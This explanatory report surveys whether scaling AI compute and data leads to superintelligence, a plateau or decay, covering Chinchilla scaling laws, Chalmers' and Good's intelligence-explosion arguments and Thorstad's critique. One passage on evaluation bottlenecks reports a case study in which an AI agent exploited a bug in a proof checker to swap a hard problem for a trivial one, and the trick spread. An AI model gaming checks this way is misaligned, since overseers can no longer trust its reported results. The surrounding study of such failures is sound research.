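# Whether scaling computing and data leads to superintelligence, a plateau or degraded AI

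## What scaling is and which outcomes are in dispute

Scaling an AI system means improving it mainly by making it bigger, with more adjustable numbers inside the model, more data to learn from, and more arithmetic, called compute, spent on the learning. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of OpenAI's progress from its first language model, GPT-1, to GPT-4 came from a millionfold increase in one kind of training. Researchers disagree about where scaling leads. Some expect systems that outperform people at nearly everything. Others expect the gains to run out, and a third group worries about models that get worse, or that grow stronger and less dependable at the same time.

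### How developers train and run a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them. They start out random, so the first predictions are random too. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of mostly human-made text. At each token, the training procedure compares the prediction with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have made that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it.

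Training reduces a model's loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one in seven would have a loss of 1.95.

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the correction. A training run therefore needs roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens.

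Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to complete tasks, such as solving a maths problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass tests. The model attempts a task, and the training procedure adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. This stage used to take little compute compared with pretraining. For example, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model, took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. The paper also reports that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from its reasoning model o1 to a successor, o3.

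Compute also goes into inference, the work a finished model does each time someone uses it. Reasoning systems write out intermediate steps before they answer, and more steps take more compute. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from work after pretraining and from extra compute at the time of use. These two can partly substitute for each other. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, argues in an essay that when a model can solve a task at all, using more compute for inference is often more efficient than using more for reinforcement learning, but that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve tasks it could not have solved with any amount of inference.

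Final training runs account for only part of AI companies' compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest of the spending went to experiments, machine-generated training data and unreleased models. Companies also pay for inference, the compute used to run models for customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The claim that scaling has stopped or is continuing therefore means little unless the kind of compute is specified.

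### What the scaling laws fit

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many small models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that loss fell along a power law as model size, data or compute grew. With ample data, doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by 5%. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and they saw no bend at the upper end, but they wrote that the trends "must eventually level off" because human language is never perfectly predictable.

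Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers with ten times the compute to make their model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much data. That advice was superseded after Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. The results differed partly because of the schedule on which developers shrink the parameter adjustments during a run. A run does best when this schedule ends about when the data does, but Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule throughout, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

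Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice. DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

The formula they fitted, which people now call the Chinchilla law, is

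L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss after pretraining. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, N, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on a finite number of tokens, D. The constants A, B, a and b come from fitting the curve to finished training runs. Scaling can reduce only A/N^a and B/D^b, which together make up the reducible loss.

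The published constants were slightly wrong because the original fitting program stopped too early, and rounding in the published text added to the error. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the curve. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

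With these values, Chinchilla's size term is 482.01 divided by 70 billion to the power 0.3478, which is 0.081. Its data term is 0.075. Multiplying both N and D by ten raises compute a hundredfold. It also divides the size term by 10^0.3478, or 2.23, and the data term by 10^0.3658, or 2.32. The last column shows the result of multiplying both by ten again.

| | Chinchilla | Both × 10 | Both × 100 |
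|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion | 7 trillion |
| Tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion | 140 trillion |
| Training operations | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^27 |
| Size term | 0.081 | 0.037 | 0.016 |
| Data term | 0.075 | 0.032 | 0.014 |
| Reducible loss | 0.157 | 0.069 | 0.030 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.886 | 1.848 |

Using a hundred times the compute cuts the reducible loss by a little more than half but the total loss by less than 5%, so optimists and sceptics can each cite an accurate figure. (With the original, unrounded constants, the reducible loss falls by almost exactly half, from 0.227 to 0.113.) The smaller model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among about 7.2 equally likely tokens, compared with 6.6 for the larger model and 6.2 for a perfect one.

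Kaplan and colleagues argued for tracking the reducible loss, which is the gap between a model's loss and the lowest loss any model could reach. Appending random tokens to every test text would raise the average loss by a constant that no model could remove. Every percentage improvement in total loss would then look smaller, though the models would be exactly as good as before. This is a good reason not to dismiss a 5% improvement as trivial. But each further halving of the reducible loss still takes roughly another fiftyfold increase in compute, for an absolute gain half the size of the last.

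Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known training run as of mid-2026. That is between eight and nine times the compute in the middle column. The formula would not give a reliable loss for Grok 4, because it covers only pretraining, and Khatri and colleagues report that xAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

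The Chinchilla scaling law has held up well as a guide to dividing training compute between model size and data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that this barely affected the best ratio, which stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio minimises loss for a given training budget, but developers now ignore it because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter.

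The law is much less reliable as a forecast. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E with a standard error of 0.03, nearly half of the reducible loss left in the middle column, so we know only roughly how much further the loss can fall. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four sets of training runs from the literature and looked for every version of the formula that fitted the data at least as well as the standard method's answer. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The compute needed to reach the same loss differed between these curves by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set. Part of that spread comes from imperfect fitting methods, but they show with an artificial example that it can remain even with near-perfect fitting. A straight line through past results is good evidence for the next increase in scale, but the same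 data support very different estimates of the compute needed several increases later.

Reinforcement learning has its own curve, and a shorter record. Khatri and colleagues measured how often a model solved maths problems it had not trained on, and fitted

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

Here R is the pass rate after C units of compute, R₀ the pass rate near the start, R_max the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and k the steepness. The curve is S-shaped, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then flattening. Any pass rate has to flatten by 100%, but these ceilings were well below that, and using higher numerical precision in one part of the calculation raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A curve may therefore flatten because of the training recipe, well before the approach reaches its limit. Using the first 50,000 hours of processor time, the team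 correctly predicted the result at 100,000 hours. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise found that predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. A factor of two is small compared with the hundredfold steps in the table.

### Why a lower loss does not name an ability

The Chinchilla law has no term for abilities such as arithmetic, planning a week's work or designing an experiment. Even E does not mark human level. A model at that loss would predict human text as well as anything could, but we can't infer from the formula whether it would be more or less intelligent than the people who wrote the text.

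In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak version of the scaling hypothesis, in which loss falls as a power law of compute, from a strong version, in which new cognitive abilities appear as the loss falls. The weak version is testable, but they think it is uninteresting by itself. People care about the strong version, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no result could refute its usual form because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when.

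A model with lower overall loss can still be worse at some tasks. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher and beat it on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but it tied on two and did worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic.

Abilities can also seem to appear suddenly, a pattern researchers call emergence. Some of this is an effect of scoring. If a sum has a ten-token answer and earns credit only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right 70% of the time will score about 3%. At 90% per token it scores 35%, and at 98% it scores 82%, so steady improvement per token can look like a sudden jump in the score. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite an experiment in which sudden jumps in the arithmetic of GPT models disappeared once the experimenters gave credit for near misses. Even with better scoring, prediction remains difficult. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still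 describes predicting task performance from scale as an open challenge.

Loss is still linked to ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that when models share a mix of training data, those with equal loss have similar abilities, even if their designs differ. But the curve relating loss to ability varies widely between tasks, and on some tasks it changes direction. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that task accuracy often tracks compute under controlled conditions but frequently stops doing so in realistic ones, partly because later training can change results considerably even when pretraining stays the same. Finding out whether scaling produces a particular ability therefore requires measuring that ability.

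### Superintelligence, and two meanings of singularity

Definitions of superintelligence vary in strictness. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. It defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts across virtually all tasks that people care about. Its example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform them, perhaps ten times faster. A program that plays superhuman Go does not count, because it does only one thing. Looser definitions require only that a system outperform individual people across nearly all cognitive tasks. A system could therefore meet a looser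 definition years before the strict one, or never meet the strict one.

"Singularity" has two meanings, which people confuse. In mathematics, it is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite in finite time. Exponential growth never reaches such a point, because each doubling takes as long as the one before. If each doubling took half as long as the last, say a year, then six months, then three, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it could in principle arise if AI sped up AI research. In popular use, the singularity is the upheaval that would follow an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, whether or not any quantity becomes infinite.

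Only the popular meaning can describe a real event. Genewein and colleagues note that friction in finite systems normally slows such growth into an S-curve long before it would become infinite. How high growth will climb before it slows is still an open question.

### Superintelligence, plateau, decay and disorder

Superintelligence is one outcome in dispute. Another is a plateau, a long period in which added resources bring little added capability. Returns can diminish without a plateau, as in the table, where the loss keeps falling in every column. If progress stopped for lack of money or electricity, it would look like a plateau from outside, but it would not show that more compute would have been useless. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems, because anything that runs on computers can be copied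 and sped up. A plateau well above human level would fit both the prediction of superintelligence and the prediction that progress would end.

Decay means that newer models are worse than older ones. The most commonly proposed cause is model collapse, in which training on the output of earlier models makes a new model's output less varied and less accurate. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) covers theoretical work on how machine-made data could break the scaling laws in this way. Developers can keep perfect copies of older models, so existing abilities need not disappear. Decay would more plausibly take the form of new models that fail to improve on those the developer still has.

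In the outcome called disorder, models get stronger on average while their mistakes become erratic. For example, two models might each be wrong one time in ten. One always fails on the same kind of question, so its users learn to check those answers, while the other fails on a different tenth of the questions each time. Only the second is disordered, and it is much harder to trust with a long task. Disorder also differs from what researchers call jaggedness, which is unevenness between tasks, because a jagged model may be perfectly consistent about what it can and cannot do.

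These outcomes can all occur at once in different domains. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues described leading systems that had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but still had trouble counting objects in a picture or recovering from basic errors in long tasks. AI has since gone further in mathematics, and Genewein and colleagues list an AI-constructed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, among the results of 2026. One reason for the unevenness is that a computer can check many mathematical answers and reward the right ones, while few people would agree on how to score advice. Capability could therefore rise sharply where answers are easy to check and level off elsewhere. Scaling may even have opposite effects within one subject. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a proposal by Wu and Lo that, as models grow,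 performance on hard problems first falls and then rises, while performance on easy ones does the reverse.

The outcomes can also follow one another. If a shortage of chips stopped an intelligence explosion, the result would be a singularity in the popular sense followed by a plateau.

### Possible, likely, inevitable

People arguing about a singularity often start by defending one claim and end by asserting a stronger one. Calling a singularity possible means that nothing known rules it out. Genewein and colleagues make roughly this claim when they write that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out". Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

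An argument that superintelligence is likely must also assign probabilities to the conditions it depends on. If it requires five independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of being met, the chance that all five are met is only 59%. But this calculation can also give too low a probability, because conditions tend to be met or fail together and there may be more than one route to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI: more scaling, new kinds of AI, large collectives of AI systems, and AI that improves AI.

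The claim that a singularity is inevitable is much harder to support than the claim that one is possible, because it requires that no shortage, accident, law or decision could prevent it. A scaling law cannot establish that, even if it is exactly right. It predicts how much a model's loss will fall if someone trains it with, for example, ten times the parameters on ten times the data, but not whether anyone will find the data, pay for the machines or get permission to run them. Evidence of a plateau in one method counts heavily against the claim that the method must succeed, but barely against the claim that a singularity is possible.

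Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's objection to the strong scaling hypothesis applies to both camps, because no result could refute a claim that scaling will eventually succeed or that it must eventually level off. Kaplan and colleagues made a prediction in 2020 that was easier to refute. Their equations contradicted each other at around 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten, so they inferred that the trends would break down by then and guessed that language models might reach their best performance there. The contradiction came from their advice to add data slowly. Hoffmann and colleagues revised that advice in 2022, and the largest known training run has since used several hundred times 10^24 operations.

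## The case that scaling leads to superintelligence

Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, so people who expect scaling to lead to superintelligence need a further reason to think that lower loss will take AI past human ability. Some point to the history of the field, in which methods that could use more compute kept beating methods that relied on human expertise. Others argue that once one system reaches human level, anyone with enough computers can run millions of copies, which together might outperform any human organization. The oldest argument, which predates the first GPT by half a century, is that machines able to do AI research would build better machines. Each argument can fail without the others failing. For example, if individual models stopped improving at human level, the argument about running many copies would still hold.

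### Search and learning

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually win "by a large margin". He attributes this to the falling price of computing. The available compute hardly changes during a typical research project, so researchers do best in the short run by building in what they know about the problem. Over longer periods compute becomes vastly cheaper, and methods that can use more of it keep improving, while built-in knowledge stops helping and can even hinder progress.

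Sutton's first example is chess. The program that defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that two kinds of method "seem to scale arbitrarily": search, which tries many possibilities, and learning, which uses data or experience to improve.

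The strong scaling hypothesis applies this lesson to language models, holding that new cognitive abilities appear as their loss falls. Genewein and colleagues give the most general version of the argument, in which learning is a search among hypotheses about the world and planning is a search among possible futures. If intelligence is largely search, more compute produces more intelligence.

The argument for scaling has some theoretical support from AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could describe and gives the simpler ones more weight. It revises those weights as evidence comes in, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but programs can approximate it, and some approximations are guaranteed to improve with more compute. We can view training a large model to predict an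 enormous range of text as a limited version of the same procedure. On this view, no known theoretical barrier prevents today's approach from reaching superintelligence, though Genewein and colleagues call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

Brute-force approximations of AIXI need explosive growth in compute for modest gains. Strong chess engines examine only a tiny part of the possible play, using good rules of thumb to choose which moves to consider. Such shortcuts make search feasible, but they can also limit what it finds. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect that in practice individual systems will need new ideas as well as more compute, and they think that enlarging pretrained models will not by itself produce even AGI.

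Sutton's history is compatible with that, because it compares methods with one another, and the best method may still have a limit. His examples also have clear tests of success, such as winning the game or transcribing the right word, which much of science and management lacks. He does not forecast superintelligence in the essay.

### Millions of copies

Genewein and colleagues argue that superintelligence could follow even if individual systems stop at about the level of a median person, because software has advantages over brains that grow with compute. A company can copy a trained system exactly, including whatever it has learned since training. It can run the copies faster on better chips and let each copy learn from the others' experience. By their estimate, a company could multiply its artificial researchers about twentyfold within hours by reassigning computers from other work, or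 within weeks by installing new ones, whereas a human researcher takes years to train.

The argument relies on growth in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 a year, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. That would be enough to run ten billion copies of an AI system for every copy that can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth.

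Their threshold for superintelligence, tens of thousands of experts working together for ten years, looks low if labour is what counts. Fifty thousand experts would do half a million years of work in that time, while a million copies of an AI running at ten times human speed would do ten million years' worth in one year.

But more labour may not produce superintelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described a human-equivalent mind running very fast as only "weakly superhuman", and asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. The objection has less force against copies of a human-level system, since people organized into companies and research fields already achieve things that no individual could. It is still a good reason to doubt that more copies can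 make up for an ability they all lack. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question which problems a group can solve better than its members. Some work cannot be divided, and adding researchers does not speed up a slow chemical reaction.

The argument also assumes a human-level system. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's training methods will not produce one without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training.

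A weaker version of the argument doesn't require human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending on hardware stopped growing, the compute cost of a fixed piece of AI work would fall by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that now takes a very large budget, such as finding and patching nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. They call this cognitive industrialization. It could transform the economy even if the best models stopped improving, but it would not amount to superintelligence.

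### Machines that design better machines

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the self-improvement argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good thought that building the first such machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought. If Sutton is right, compute can replace much of that understanding.

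The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's paragraph into an argument that critics can attack one step at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. With his suggested time limits filled in, the argument runs:

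1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will create AI within centuries.
2. Unless a defeater intervenes, AI+ will follow AI within decades.
3. Unless a defeater intervenes, AI++ will follow AI+ within decades.
4. So, unless a defeater intervenes, AI++ will exist within centuries.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest could each be one. Chalmers did not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion nearly empty. For instance, running out of the ability to build better systems is not a defeater, so his argument would fail if that happened.

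He offers two reasons to accept the first premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and a close enough simulation of it would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too.

The second premise depends on whether people create AI by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. He expected machine learning to be extendible, unlike having children or copying a brain more and more exactly. Scaling laws support his expectation, because they describe a method that improves predictably with more parameters, data and compute, at least as measured by loss. Chalmers put little weight on hardware trends, however. He thought in 2010 that the bottleneck was software, that nobody had come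 close to finding the right algorithms, and that human-level AI before about 2040 would be a surprise.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, even infinitely many generations would end up only about 21% above the starting point. Chalmers thought the thesis plausible, partly because small differences between people seem to have large effects. For example, Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, and an average person would have invented nothing comparable. Thorstad and other critics mainly dispute this thesis, as the case for levelling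 off will show.

Chalmers also showed that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single quantity. It requires only that some ability amplifies itself, as programming might if good programmers can create better programmers, and that other abilities rise along with it. An explosion in programming skill would matter much less if skill at science or politics did not follow, and Chalmers considered the strength of such links an open question.

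### Four routes to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues bring these arguments together in a report that describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence. The routes could operate at the same time and speed one another up.

| Route | How it would work | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| More scaling | Developers keep increasing compute, model size and data | How much capability each increase buys |
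| New kinds of AI | Researchers extend or replace today's methods | What the new methods will be and what resources they will take |
| Collectives | Many AGI systems divide up work, as a company or a market does | Which problems groups solve better than individuals |
| Self-improvement | AI speeds up research on AI | Whether progress explodes, soon fades, or does something in between |

An AI system can improve itself without rewriting its own code, by using extra compute to find good answers that then become training data for its successor. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi this way, with no change to its basic design. Groups of agents might also improve by specializing, which would free resources to run more agents.

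The report lists seven possible bottlenecks. Data could run short, and so could money, chips or energy. Neural networks might prove to be the wrong foundation, research might get harder, and systems trained on human concepts might be unable to form new ones. Governments might deliberately slow development. Evaluation, the seventh, gets less public attention. Training a system to give better answers requires a way to tell which answers are better, and no existing test can do this for general ability far above the human level. A system under strong pressure to score well may also exploit flaws in the test. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group.

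They think several of these bottlenecks may only slow progress, but they do not claim to know which, and they do not assign probabilities to the routes. Having four routes makes success more likely, but shared obstacles reduce the benefit. If each route had a 50% chance of working and they were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be 94%. If a single chip shortage determined whether all four worked, the chance would still be 50%.

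### From likely to inevitable

*The Singularity Overview and Framework* (2012) separates an "Explosion thesis" from an "Inevitability thesis", which rest on different arguments. Writers who call the singularity inevitable have usually relied on Good's reasoning, a supposed law of technological progress, or competition.

Good's "unquestionably" applies only once an ultraintelligent machine exists. His earlier remark in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) was also conditional: an explosion would "clearly occur" after someone designed a good enough machine. In a passage that Vinge quotes, Good called it only "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did. The conditional claim also has a gap, because Good went from what the machine *could* design to what *would* happen. That step requires the proportionality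 thesis and a choice by the machine or its owners to continue designing better machines. Yudkowsky, who built on Good's argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, labelled the subject "An Open Problem".

The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further with his law of accelerating returns, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes as an attempt to prove that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable". He dates it to 2045, and a section of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) is headed "The Inevitability of a Transformed Future". Kurzweil (2001) argues in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that each stage of technology supplies better tools for creating the next, so progress speeds up. In his account, any one technology follows an S-curve and flattens, but a new one takes over and growth continues. His main evidence is a plot of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers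 spanning five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years before 1950 and about every year by 2001.

This shows inevitability only if a replacement always arrives in time. Four successful handovers are encouraging, but four in a row would happen 41% of the time even if each had only an 80% chance of success. Later data also fit the law poorly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, doubling roughly every 20 months. Kurzweil reported a faster rate for 2001 and expected it to increase.

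Kurzweil's mathematical model depends on a similar assumption. It makes computing power proportional to accumulated knowledge, and the growth of knowledge proportional to computing power, so both grow exponentially. Kurzweil calls this conservative, because separate innovations multiply one another's effects. But if computing power rose only with the square root of knowledge, the same model would have computing power grow linearly. Even a perfect law of hardware wouldn't show that machines will reach human-level intelligence, since Kurzweil accepts that computing capacity is necessary for it but not sufficient. He does think that a machine that reached that level would "necessarily soar past it", because it could share knowledge instantly and work much faster than a brain. That is close to the argument from copying, and it leaves open whether machines will reach human level.

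The argument from competition is that rivalry would keep people from choosing to halt progress toward superintelligence. Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the danger and feared it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Kurzweil likewise called giving up technological progress "economic suicide". When Chalmers discussed the question with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the United States would probably not try to prevent such AI, for fear that a foreign power would build it first.

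This argument assumes that no agreement could restrain every capable builder indefinitely. The later discussion of money, power and permission covers whether competition is that strong. Even if it is, competition does not guarantee that the builders will succeed. Vinge accepted that the singularity might never happen, because brains might be far more powerful than most researchers believed, or engineers might fail to automate the design of ever more complex hardware, in which case progress would level off. Kurzweil supported some narrow bans, such as one on machines that can replicate themselves in the natural environment, so he did not think competition defeats every attempt at restraint.

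Chalmers took the singularity very seriously but rejected the claim that it must happen. He thought the most likely obstacles were motivational: people might decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems might decide against building successors. He granted that a single AI+ system determined to create something greater might be enough to lead to superintelligence if it came first. But if other AI+ systems already existed, they might be able to control it and block that path.

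## The case that progress will level off

Few critics call a singularity impossible. The AI researcher Toby Walsh gave six arguments that one may happen but probably won't. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, examined all six and reached similar conclusions, though he thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did. Critics who expect steady growth instead of an explosion may still expect superintelligence, only later. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers whether intelligence has an upper bound. Superintelligence would be impossible only if such a bound existed and lay close to human ability, and in chess and Go, at least, it does not.

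### Thorstad's target

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues in detail against an intelligence explosion. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come near the human level. He disputes the hypothesis that self-improving systems will then grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond people and human history changes sharply.

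That requires remarkable growth. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most advocates envision faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows more than a thousandfold within 18 months, and reaches infinity at the 18-month mark.

Thorstad uses an example from demography to warn that a quantity can follow a hyperbolic curve for decades and then depart from it. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to flatten at around 11 billion by 2100.

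Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply in *Rebooting the Singularity* that the singularity hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. They think the weak one is nearly as worrying for safety, has better arguments behind it and is harder to attack. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, similarly calls the most extreme scenarios "highly improbable" but says self-improvement could credibly produce changes that matter for safety within a short time.

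In an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad called the weak hypothesis "an entirely different claim" and accused people who use the label of backing away from what singularity theorists had said. He did not name Kirk-Giannini and Davidson. He has a point about the history, since an anthology on the subject had included accelerating growth in the definition by 2012. But the weaker claim may still be true, and it may be enough, since by Thorstad's own arithmetic, intelligence that doubled every two years would be a thousand times higher in two decades. His reasons for doubt should therefore be tested against both versions.

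### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

He begins with the burden of proof. Sustained hyperbolic growth is so unusual that he gives it a low probability before looking at any arguments. Showing that it is physically possible, or that nothing rules it out, barely raises that probability. This is a fair objection to the strong version. It has much less force against the claim that AI will improve quickly for a few years, because technologies have often done that. It also doesn't apply to superintelligence that arrives slowly.

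Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they got less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not make ideas easier to find, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. He makes an exception for the part of the difficulty that comes from having to master an ever larger body of knowledge, because AI is good at that.

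Thorstad also grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond what people know. Defenders of the weak version need research to go only that far. Harder problems also slow progress only if research effort fails to keep up. Thorstad himself cites Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold, but the doublings continued because companies spent vastly more on research. If AI systems can do research, developers can increase the effort by running more copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* estimates that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Harder ideas therefore delay superintelligence, but they prevent an explosion only if difficulty rises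 faster than effort.

Bottlenecks could also limit progress. Suppose AI can speed up nine-tenths of the work of building better AI, but not the remaining tenth. Even if the nine-tenths took no time, the whole process would run only ten times faster. Thorstad thinks some steps will be hard to speed up, such as mining materials, building chip factories and generating power.

A tenfold cap would stop growth from accelerating forever, but it would still let researchers do ten years' work in one, which is roughly what defenders of the weak version have in mind. The cap also rises if AI learns to do more of the work. If only a hundredth of the work resists automation, the cap is a hundredfold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) builds this into an economic model and finds that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation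 spreads fast enough. In one simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The outcome then depends on how fast the share of work that resists automation shrinks, and Thorstad would reasonably ask for evidence that it will.

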